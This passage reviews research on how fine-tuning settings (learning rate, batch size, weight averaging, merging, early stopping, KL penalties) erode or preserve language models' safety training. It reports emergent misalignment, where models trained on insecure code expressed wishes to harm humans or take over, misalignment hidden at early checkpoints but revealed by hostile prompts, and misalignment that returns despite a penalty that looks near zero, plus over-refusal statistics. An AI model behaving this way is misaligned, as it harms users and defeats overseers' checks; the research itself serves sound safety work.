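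For the Think models, SFT included about 90,000 safety prompts and DPO about 12,000. The reinforcement learning data covered maths, code, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. A KL penalty would therefore have acted on few harmful requests, and removing it may have affected refusals less than it seems. The developers don't report a matching run with a penalty. The final 7B Think run would take six days with their newer software, so comparing seven runs with a penalty to seven without would take 84 days on the same machines.

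Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, also report that safety held up or improved after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They studied Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on maths or code, and tested them on five sets of harmful prompts. Their theory, however, assumes a KL penalty. It gives this formula for each prompt:

change in the share of safe answers = covariance of safety and exp(reward / β) / average of exp(reward / β)

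The covariance is calculated over the reference model's answers and measures whether safe answers tend to earn more or less reward than unsafe ones. If safety and reward are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. In the earlier example with 1% compliance, unsafe answers earn more, and the formula gives a fall in safety of 6 percentage points at β = 0.5, in line with the rise in compliance from 1% to 7%.

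Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case limit on the change, but it is loose. In the same example, it allows a change of 60 points at β = 0.5, ten times the actual change. At β = 0.1 it exceeds 100 points, so it rules nothing out. The theory also describes the best solution for each prompt separately, but training on maths changes weights that the model also uses to answer harmful requests. Its refusals can therefore change even if the maths reward is unrelated to safety.

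The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theory, but they compare algorithms, model sizes and tasks rather than penalty strengths. Cho and colleagues also used early stopping in their own training runs, which could have helped preserve refusals with or without a penalty.

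## Choosing learning rate, batch size and weight averaging for later fine-tuning

The settings used to fine-tune a finished model affect how much of its safety training survives. Fine-tuning on harmless data tends to do more damage at high learning rates and small batch sizes, and averaging the new weights with the original ones can reduce the damage. However, some datasets do almost no harm at ordinary settings, while others do a lot even at the recommended ones. Lowering the learning rate helps only up to a point, because the model must then train longer to learn the same task.

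### How far and how erratically the weights move

Fine-tuning starts from the safe model's weights, so any setting that keeps the weights near their starting values acts as a regularizer. With Adam, the limit on a weight's total movement is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. Larger batches lower this limit because they mean fewer steps per epoch. The table shows the limit for one epoch on 50,000 examples, about the size of Alpaca:

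| Learning rate | Batch size | Steps | Most a weight can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 128 | 391 | 0.008 |
| 0.00005 | 128 | 391 | 0.020 |
| 0.00002 | 16 | 3,125 | 0.063 |
| 0.00005 | 16 | 3,125 | 0.156 |

The limit in the last row is 20 times the limit in the first. Real weights move much less than these limits allow, because successive steps partly cancel out.

Batch size also affects how erratic the training steps are. The random error in a gradient shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so going from 16 examples to 128 divides the error by about 2.8. People whose hardware cannot hold a large batch can get almost the same effect with gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several small batches before each step.

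Erratic changes to a model's weights may harm safety more than general ability. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, added random noise to a chat model's weights. At a noise standard deviation of 0.004, the model's safety training no longer worked, but its general performance was declining only slowly.

### Damage at the recommended settings

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless datasets for one epoch. For the Llama model they used the officially recommended learning rate of 0.00002 and batch size of 128. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst score:

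| Training data | Llama-2-7b-Chat before | Llama-2-7b-Chat after | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | 0% | 18.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

In every case examined, requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning got harmful answers more often than other requests.

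Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.00005 and tried batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 on Alpaca. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the Llama model more harmful. They suggest that large, unstable updates moved the model further from its safety training. But smaller batches make the steps both noisier and more numerous, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes made the model more harmful.

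Training for more epochs on Alpaca did not always make the models more harmful. Qi and colleagues think that overfitting also made the models worse at answering harmful requests. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a learning rate as high as 0.00005 ruins the model's safety early on, so further epochs do little more damage. That could explain a similar result when Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model on 100 harmful examples at that rate, but it fits the Alpaca result less well because those runs used the recommended settings.

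The number of epochs mattered much more in another experiment, which used ten examples that taught the models to be "absolutely obedient" but contained nothing openly harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful answers was 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. The Llama model's rate was 54.2% after three epochs, 72.1% after five and 68.2% after ten.

The direction in which the weights move can matter more than the distance. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model on ten openly harmful examples for only five steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, so no weight could move by much more than 0.00025. Half of the model's answers to harmful requests then got the worst score. In the Alpaca run, the weights could move about 30 times as far, but only 16.1% of answers got the worst score.

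### Tuning the settings

Kim and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent fine-tuning on harmless data from damaging safety. They varied the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation, and trained for more epochs when the settings slowed learning. They used keyword matching to measure the attack success rate (ASR) on 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, in which a judge model gives answers to ordinary questions a score from 1 to 10.

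They also compared tuning with other ways of protecting Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Method | Needs safety data | ASR after Dolly | MT-Bench after Dolly | ASR after Alpaca | MT-Bench after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | No | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| Tuned settings | No | 4.62% | 4.89 | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Penalty on large weight changes | No | 14.42% | 3.81 | 18.46% | 4.13 |
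| Moving average of the weights | No | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3.08% | 5.38 |
| Mixing in safety examples | Yes | 4.81% | 4.30 | 9.81% | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.58% | 3.81 | 2.31% | 4.16 |

A-GEM adjusts each update so that it should not increase the loss on a set of safety examples. It gave the lowest attack success rate on both datasets but reduced the MT-Bench score. The moving average was safer and more useful than mixing in safety examples. The penalty on large weight changes, which resembles L2-SP, barely improved safety, although a stronger penalty might have done more.

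On Dolly, tuning the training settings cut the number of harmful answers from 83 to 24 and raised the MT-Bench score. The higher score does not show that the model learned Dolly equally well, because MT-Bench measures general chat ability, which fine-tuning on these datasets can reduce. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 5.40 on MT-Bench before fine-tuning, 3.92 after training on Alpaca and 3.36 after Dolly. The two studies used different judges, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a model that had barely changed could do well on both safety and MT-Bench. A stricter test would measure how well each model had learned the new data.

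Tuning helped much less against jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, the ASR of the Llama model trained on Dolly fell from 57.5% to 48.9%. Its score on harmless prompts from the same collection also fell, from 80.5% to 74.8%, so part of the improvement may come from over-refusal.

Two smaller models showed the same pattern. Tuning cut the attack success rate on AdvBench from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for a 3-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. Both still gave harmful answers to about two-thirds of the WildJailbreak prompts. The comparison doesn't include the original models, so some of this weakness may predate the fine-tuning.

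### Whether poor optimization is to blame

Kim and colleagues conclude that poor optimization choices, rather than an unavoidable trade-off, often cause the loss of safety. Their tuning results support this, but their default batch size was only 16 (8 on each of two GPUs). Qi and colleagues used 128, with the same learning rate, and still saw clear damage. The recommended settings may therefore already provide part of the safety that Kim and colleagues gained by tuning from a batch size of 16.

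The data also matter. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on ORCA, a Microsoft dataset of instructions and detailed answers. The ASR was 0% after training on 15,000 ORCA examples and 0.19% after 50,000, compared with 18.46% after training on about 50,000 Alpaca examples. If the ORCA runs also used the default settings, which the paper implies but does not state, then the same settings that worked poorly for Alpaca were safe for ORCA.

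The reason for the difference is unclear. ORCA was slightly more similar to a safety dataset than Dolly or Alpaca was, but its similarity score was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Kim and colleagues consider too low to fully explain the difference. ORCA's answers may also be closer in style to what a chat model would write. This would fit the experiment by Fraser and colleagues, in which training a model on its own answers did much less harm than training it on human-written ones.

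The data and the settings probably act together, with the data determining which way the weights move and the settings limiting how far. A dataset that does not push the model away from refusing needs no special care, but a dataset like Alpaca does more damage when the settings allow more movement.

Some of the largest losses of safety came from training settings that also damaged the model's general abilities. In Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning run, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost most of its refusals after 100 Alpaca examples, but its MMLU accuracy also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples, accuracy was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and few developers would release such a model.

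The result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more worrying. After training on the same 100 examples, its ASR rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. A developer who checked only general ability could easily miss the problem.

### Averaging the weights

The moving average in the table of methods is an exponential moving average (EMA), a running average in which recent weights count most. After each training step, the software updates it as follows:

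new average = μ × old average + (1 − μ) × current weights

The average starts as a copy of the original model, and μ sets how slowly it changes. Kim and colleagues intended it to retain safety knowledge from the original model and prevent abrupt changes. They tried three values of μ on Dolly:

| μ | ASR | MT-Bench score | Original copy's share after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 15.96% | 4.46 | None |
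| 0.01 | 10.19% | 4.00 | Almost none |
| 0.25 | 2.70% | 4.33 | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 3.29 | 1% |

The formula does not explain these results. At μ = 0.25, the original copy has almost vanished from the average after five steps, while an epoch on Dolly takes about 900 steps at a batch size of 16. For the original copy to still make up half the average at the end of the epoch, μ would have to be about 0.9992. At μ = 0.01, the average is 99% the current weights, so the averaged model should behave almost exactly like the model without averaging, but its ASR was nearly six points lower.

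The software may differ from the printed formula. For example, it may have copied the average back into the model after every step. That would multiply the learning rate by 1 − μ, or 0.75 at μ = 0.25, which seems too small a change to cut the ASR by more than 80%. Random variation between runs could also explain part of the difference, since Kim and colleagues report single figures without a spread across seeds. They also give the default μ as 0.1 in one place but report the main Dolly result at μ = 0.25. Anyone who wants to use the method should therefore retest it first.

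A simpler option is to merge the two models once, after fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) uses this formula:

merged weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

An idealized case shows why this can work. Suppose the task loss is lowest at the fine-tuned weights, the safety loss is lowest at the original weights, and each rises with the square of the distance from its lowest point. The merged model then keeps 1 − (1 − α)² of the improvement on the task but only α² of the damage to safety. This is 75% of the improvement and 25% of the damage at α = 0.5, and 91% and 49% at α = 0.7.

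*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* reports that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety while preserving performance on the new task, without any extra data. Kim and colleagues also found that an equal mix of the original and fine-tuned weights was safer than the fine-tuned model and kept general performance fairly steady.

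*SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only the fine-tuned layers whose safety has degraded. In tests on four models, it consistently balanced safety and task performance better than the other defences. However, it needs a second model trained on safety data, so it requires more than a change of settings.

### How harmless updates can become harmful

Even a well-chosen learning rate may not fully protect safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning can begin in a direction that does not affect safety and then curve into one that does. They call the circumstances in which this happens the alignment instability condition. It has three parts:

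1. **Safety depends on a few directions.** Small weight changes in these sensitive directions do a lot of damage, while changes in most other directions do very little.
2. **The first updates avoid them.** At the start, the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
3. **The gradient turns.** As the weights move, the gradient changes and begins to point partly into the sensitive directions.

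If g is the fine-tuning gradient at the start and t is the training time, the change in the weights early in training is approximately

−t × g + ½t² × (∇g)g

where ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. For plain gradient descent with small steps, t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second can move into them. The distance moved in those directions then grows with t². Because the damage grows with the square of that distance, it grows with t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

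A hypothetical model with two weights shows the effect. Both weights start at zero. The first, x, controls the new task, and the second, y, controls safety. The fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.2xy, and the safety loss is 50y². At the start, only x affects the fine-tuning loss, so the first update leaves y alone. Once x has grown, increasing y also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training starts to move it:

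| Training time (t) | x | y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 8 |

A defence that checks only the first gradient would detect no problem. Springer and colleagues therefore argue that blocking updates in a fixed set of sensitive directions gives only temporary protection, and that a defence needs to track those directions as they change.

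### Evidence for the theory

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. The measured sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, as the first part of the condition requires. They also scored each fine-tuning run by how far it moved the weights in those directions. When they updated every weight, the scores mostly separated datasets that caused serious harm from those that caused less. When they used LoRA, the scores did not clearly separate them.

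They did not measure how the gradient turns, because the calculation takes too much compute for models of this size. They also did not vary the learning rate or test whether the damage grows with t⁴. Their mathematical guarantee is incomplete because it allows an error that can grow with t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 against 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the error could cancel the predicted damage in the early period that the theory describes.

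Springer and colleagues' claim that the loss of safety is inevitable applies only where their conditions hold. In their experiments, LoRA training on 100 maths problems or on dialogue summaries changed Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness score only from 1.11 to 1.10 out of 5. Updating every weight raised it to 1.38 with the maths problems and 1.77 with the summaries.

Other measurements support only part of the theory. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracked Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples. At first, the weights drifted quickly towards those of a model trained to be harmful, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Damage that grows faster than distance fits the theory. The rapid early drift fits less well, because the theory predicts that movement in sensitive directions starts slowly, though the two studies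 define those directions differently.

Guo and colleagues also found that safety training made the model roughly 100 times less sensitive across most layers, and that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then increased the sensitivity of part of the last layer about elevenfold. The damage may therefore depend both on how far fine-tuning moves the weights along the sensitive directions and on how it changes those directions.

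### What a small learning rate can and cannot do

For a fixed number of steps, cutting the learning rate to a tenth also cuts t to a tenth. In the two-weight example, this reduces the safety loss by a factor of 10,000, but the model makes only a tenth of the progress on the task. Making the run ten times longer to catch up returns t to its old value and brings back almost all of the damage.

The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a lower learning rate to help at equal task performance. In the two-weight example, a single large step to x = 1 would even leave y at zero, because the gradient could not change direction partway through the step. The benefit of low learning rates in real experiments probably comes from effects the theory leaves out, such as overshooting and the noise from small batches.

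In *Forgetting in Language Models*, lowering the fine-tuning learning rate to reduce forgetting also had diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, halving it again doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same loss on the new task without reducing forgetting further. The study used very small models and did not test refusals.

A developer can look for this point by lowering the learning rate in stages, training each model to the same task performance and measuring its ASR. Once the ASR stops falling, lowering the rate further only adds computing time. The developer then needs another method to reduce any remaining damage, such as merging, different data or a penalty for changing the model's answers.

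The learning rate can also vary within a run. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that simply lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting but left accuracy on the new task well below competitive levels. The paper instead proposes FINCH, which uses a smaller learning rate on batches where the model's loss is high and a larger one as the loss falls. High losses are most common early in fine-tuning, when updates are most likely to damage existing abilities. FINCH was designed to protect general abilities, so its effect on refusals would need a separate test.

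## Choosing when to stop fine-tuning

Stopping a fine-tuning run early limits how far the weights move, as a lower learning rate does, and in reinforcement learning it can act much like a KL penalty. The right time to stop depends on what the run is for. Someone fine-tuning a safe model on a new task needs to stop before the model loses its safety training. A developer doing the safety training needs to continue until the model reliably refuses harmful requests, but stop before it starts refusing harmless ones.

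In experiments on emergent misalignment, models often learned the new task before they became misaligned, though not on every kind of data. One study found that models given more safety training reverted faster, but the study tested only later training that directly opposed the safety training.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

Most of the evidence about when to stop later fine-tuning concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The data contained nothing about hurting people, but the model's answers to unrelated questions sometimes expressed a willingness to kill humans or a wish to take over the world. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers. The best-known misalignment rate, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting.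 On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained copies of each open model on insecure code and others on secure code, using LoRA for about 40 steps. The test had 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a run as misaligned if the insecure-code copy scored significantly lower than the secure-code copy.

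Only 2 of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both of the seeds tested. Three others did so with one seed. For these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the end of training to the latest checkpoint at which the insecure-code copy was not significantly worse than the secure-code copy. They then measured how much of its final skill at writing insecure code the model had learned by that point:

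| Model | Share of task learned | Last safe step (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 93.3% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 100% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 96.6% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 75.1% | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 87.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 100% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 98.5% | 36 |

In five of the seven runs, the safe checkpoint kept at least 90% of the task performance, and the average was 93%. The models had learned most of the task before their other behaviour became measurably worse. The last safe step for Qwen3-235B was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other, so a developer cannot reuse the step found in one run for the next.

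These checkpoints may be less safe than they look, because a difference that is not statistically significant can still be large. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base finished its other run 1.34 points below the secure-code copy but did not count as misaligned (p = 0.205), while Qwen3-235B did count as misaligned with a smaller gap of 1.02 points. DeepSeek's p-value implies a standard error of about 1.1 points, so its true gap could have been more than 3 points.

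Taking the latest checkpoint that passes also favours checkpoints that pass by chance. Suppose three late checkpoints are all misaligned and the test has an 80% chance of detecting the problem in each. If the results are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one passes.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave Schreiber and Goldstein only the final version of GPT-4o, so they could not choose an earlier checkpoint. Instead, they cut the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The misalignment gap between the copies trained on insecure and secure code fell 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. Training at the default rate seems to have gone well past what the task required. Schreiber and Goldstein tried only one reduced rate, so another might work better.

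### When early stopping fails

Early stopping works only if the model learns the task before the unwanted behaviour. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the sentence test. One had no safe checkpoint, and the other 11 were safe only within the first four steps. At their safe checkpoints, these 11 had completed an average of 39% of the total fall in training loss, and none had reached 90%. The task and the test overlap here, since a model that has learned to give dangerous medical advice is likely to do badly on sentences about human safety.

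The results also depend on which behaviour the experimenter measures. In 13 of the code runs, models became less truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common false beliefs. Early stopping avoided this in 11 of the 13, and the models still learned 99% of the task on average. In the other two, truthfulness fell almost immediately, when one model had learned 6% of the task and the other had learned none. Of the 15 runs in which models became misaligned or less truthful, only five showed both changes, so a developer who monitored one kind of behaviour could easily miss the other.

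A checkpoint can also pass the usual test and still hide misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models hostile system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message. The table shows the share of misaligned answers:

| Model and prompts | Secure-code copy | Early-stopped | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, told to be evil | 36% | 45% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, three hostile prompts | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

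Early stopping prevented much of the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1. In Qwen3-235B, it mostly hid the misalignment, since the early-stopped model behaved much like the fully trained one under hostile prompts. Dubiński and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model that passed the standard questions but failed them in a code-like format.

This evidence does not show that early stopping protects refusals, because there was little loss to prevent. GPT-4o still refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT after training on insecure code, compared with 99.0% after training on secure code. Benign fine-tuning can damage refusals much faster. The Llama model that Guo and colleagues trained lost most of its refusals within 25 steps, and Qi and colleagues found that extra epochs on Alpaca did not always do further harm. If most of the damage happens in the first few steps, there may be no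 checkpoint that is both safe and useful.

### Whether a different learning schedule would help

Early stopping leaves a model less thoroughly trained. A better learning schedule might avoid this drawback if it led to weights that fit the new data equally well without broad misalignment.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared learning-rate schedules for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, some restarted it partway through, and others cycled it up and down. The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in alignment score.

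On a set of questions about harmful behaviour, the largest difference between schedules was 14.4 points out of 100 with 24 questions, 4.1 points with 100 questions and 1.5 points with all 320. Most of the apparent advantage was therefore noise from the small sample. Scores on the full set averaged only 18, so all the runs may have been too badly misaligned to differ much. However, the largest difference was also only about 4 points on 200 ordinary user questions, where harmlessness scores averaged 68. Training loss predicted misalignment much better than the schedule did.

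This seems to conflict with the success of early stopping, but the two studies hold different things fixed. The following figures are hypothetical:

| Step | Training loss | Share of task learned | Alignment score (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 93% | 9.0 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 99% | 7.5 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 100% | 6.0 |

Schreiber and Goldstein would choose step 10, where the model has learned most of the task and is still well aligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues would compare schedules at the same loss and might find they all score about 7.5 at a loss of 0.8. Both results are possible if skill at the task levels off while the loss keeps falling.

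The two studies also used different training data. Financial advice is closer to medical advice than to code, and Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs also became misaligned while the training loss still had far to fall. So the studies broadly agree where their data are most alike.

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a lower learning rate might help a model find a narrower solution when the task and the misalignment develop together. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found no sign of such a solution, but they tested schedules on only one model and one dataset. The GPT-4o result does not settle the disagreement. It includes no comparison at equal training loss, so the lower learning rate may only have stopped the model at an earlier point on the same path.

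### Misalignment that returns despite a constraint

Another approach is to constrain what the model learns instead of shortening the run. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They found 20 features in layer 20 that controlled misalignment. Pushing these features in one direction made the original model misaligned, and pushing them the other way reduced misalignment in an already misaligned model.

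They then fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice with this penalty added to the training loss:

λ × the sum of (movement in the misaligned direction)²

The movement is how far each feature has shifted from its value in the original model. The penalty does not apply to shifts in the other direction or to changes in any other features.

After one epoch without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of the test prompts. With λ at 1,000, the rate was 21%. With λ at 100,000, it was 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent.

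Misalignment gradually returned as training continued, even under strong penalties. With λ at 3,000, it reached about 32% after two epochs. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the blocked features had not become active again. Replacing the fine-tuned model's layer 20 activations with the original model's while generating answers removed the misalignment completely. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the first 20 layers had probably learned to produce the behaviour through other features. Blocking some of these as well kept misalignment lower but did not remove the need to choose a stopping point.

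A penalty near zero is therefore not a reliable sign that training can safely continue. In this case, a developer watching only the penalty would have seen no warning while almost a third of the answers became misaligned.

### Whether more safety training lasts longer

Stopping safety training too soon is risky, but Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that training for longer has its own risk. Elasticity is their term for a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour when later training disturbs it.

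In their argument, a language model is a way to compress text. A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so a text with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Lowering the training loss means compressing the training data into fewer bits. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits overall by favouring its largest dataset.

Now suppose a developer adds a small amount of new data. The model compresses both the pretraining data and the safety data slightly less well, and Ji and colleagues derive that, up to a constant factor:

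loss of compression on safety data ≈ k × loss of compression on pretraining data

Here k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data. With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 20 million of safety data, k is 100,000. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring much further.

The derivation assumes that a single model compresses all the datasets together, so the order of training makes no difference. In practice, developers train on the datasets one after another, and only the latest one affects the current gradients. The argument may help explain why safety training is fragile, but the size of k does not predict how much safety a particular fine-tuning run will remove.

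Ji and colleagues first tested whether models go back to earlier behaviour more easily than they move forward. They saved three checkpoints during SFT and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers (forward) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The loss may also have been lower because the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

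A second experiment is more relevant to when to stop. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models given more safe answers were safer before the unsafe training, but they lost safety faster during it and ended up less safe than models given fewer. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

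The spring comparison does not explain this result, because a larger safety dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring, which should stretch less under the same pull. The later data also trained the model to do the exact opposite of what it learned in safety training, so the experiment does not show that a heavily safety-trained model would lose more refusals when a customer fine-tunes it on harmless data.

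There is some evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 examples from Dolly. Choosing the examples with the largest gradients left the model closer to the pretrained model than choosing examples with moderate gradients did (KL divergence of 0.14 against 0.18). It also left the model further from the safety-trained model (0.25 against 0.17) and raised the attack success rate (18.4% against 5.8%). All runs started from the same safety-trained model, so they do not show whether more safety training would have strengthened the pull.

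The variety of the safety data may matter as well as the amount. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how fine-tuning changes the share of safe answers. In its simplest form, part of the change is a "rebound force":

−(share of safe answers) × (concentration of safe answers) + (share of unsafe answers) × (concentration of unsafe answers)

Concentration is the sum of the squared probabilities of the next tokens. It is 1 if all the safe answers continue with the same token, and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten. Suppose 95% of answers are safe and the unsafe ones are spread evenly over ten tokens. The force is −0.945 if the safe answers all use one token, but only −0.09 if they are also spread evenly over ten. This fits the finding by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues that later training easily overwrites stock refusals.

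The formula less clearly supports the idea that deeper safety training reverts faster. It multiplies the force by the product of the shares of safe and unsafe answers, which is 0.0475 for a model that is 95% safe and 0.0099 for one that is 99% safe. In this simplified form, the safer model would change more slowly at first, although Huang, Chen and Dong conclude that strongly aligned models are easier to reverse. A developer may therefore do better to vary the safe answers than to stop safety training early.

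### Balancing safety against over-refusal

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for fine-tuning settings that made a model safe without making it refuse too much. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training, and fine-tuned it on 1,200 harmful requests with safe answers. They tried all 108 combinations of six learning rates, three numbers of epochs and six batch sizes. They measured unsafe answers for all 108 models and over-refusal on XSTest for 60 of them.

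To rank the 60 models, they used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests handled safely (a) and the share of harmless requests answered (b):

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that refuses everything would have a = 1 and b = 0, so it would score zero. The best model used a learning rate of 0.000001, two epochs and a total batch size of 8. It trained for 300 steps, so no weight could move by much more than 0.0003. Most of the 60 settings performed well, so the exact stopping point may not have mattered much.

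The best model used the lowest learning rate and smallest batch size in the search, so lower values of either might have done better. Li, Yu and colleagues did not test over-refusal at the two highest learning rates. They identified refusals on XSTest by keyword matching, so they may have missed some.

The mix of data had a much larger effect on over-refusal than the amount of safety data. In separate runs, Li, Yu and colleagues varied the number of safety examples and then added harmless requests that looked harmful, with helpful answers:

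| Safety examples | Harmless but suspicious-looking examples | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,800 | 0 | 0.70% | 12.2% |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.10% | 1.4% |

Tripling the safety data from 600 to 1,800 examples raised over-refusal by less than one point. Adding the harmless examples cut over-refusal by more than ten points, with only a small rise in unsafe answers. A developer whose model refuses too much should therefore try changing the data before shortening the safety training.

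Li, Yu and colleagues did not fine-tune their finished models on another task, so the setting with the best balance may not be the one whose safety training lasts best. Suppose one epoch of safety training gives an attack success rate of 6% that rises to 20% after benign fine-tuning, while three epochs give 2% that rises to 28%. Three epochs would look better in a search like theirs, but the model trained for one epoch would be safer after customers fine-tuned it.

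### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

Someone fine-tuning a safe model on a new task can choose a checkpoint as follows:

1. Before training, set a minimum score on the new task and the largest acceptable rise in ASR. Set similar limits for over-refusal, truthfulness and general conduct.
2. Test the original model. Comparing checkpoints only with a fine-tuned control can hide damage that both share. The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, gave misaligned answers 22% of the time even without a hostile prompt.
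3. Save checkpoints often at the start, for example after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and at regular intervals after that.
4. Run all the tests on each checkpoint, including prompts that resemble the training data and hostile system prompts.
5. Reject any checkpoint whose rise in ASR could plausibly exceed the limit. If the original model and the checkpoint each have an ASR of 5% on 430 prompts, the upper 95% limit on the rise is about 2.4 points. With 100 prompts it is about 5.1 points.
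6. Choose the earliest remaining checkpoint that reaches the task target. Test it again on new prompts, and repeat the run with other seeds to see how stable the result is.

A developer can use a similar procedure for safety training, but should also give each promising checkpoint the same benign fine-tuning, on several kinds of data, and compare the results before and after. This takes many more runs, and customers may still fine-tune on data unlike anything the developer tried.

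Sometimes no checkpoint will pass, as with the medical advice. The developer then has to change the data or the training method, or try to repair the model. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten safety examples, and Huang, Chen and Dong found that models relearned safe behaviour faster than they had first learned it. After a repair, the developer needs to rerun the full set of tests, since the repair may restore refusals without fixing other behaviour.

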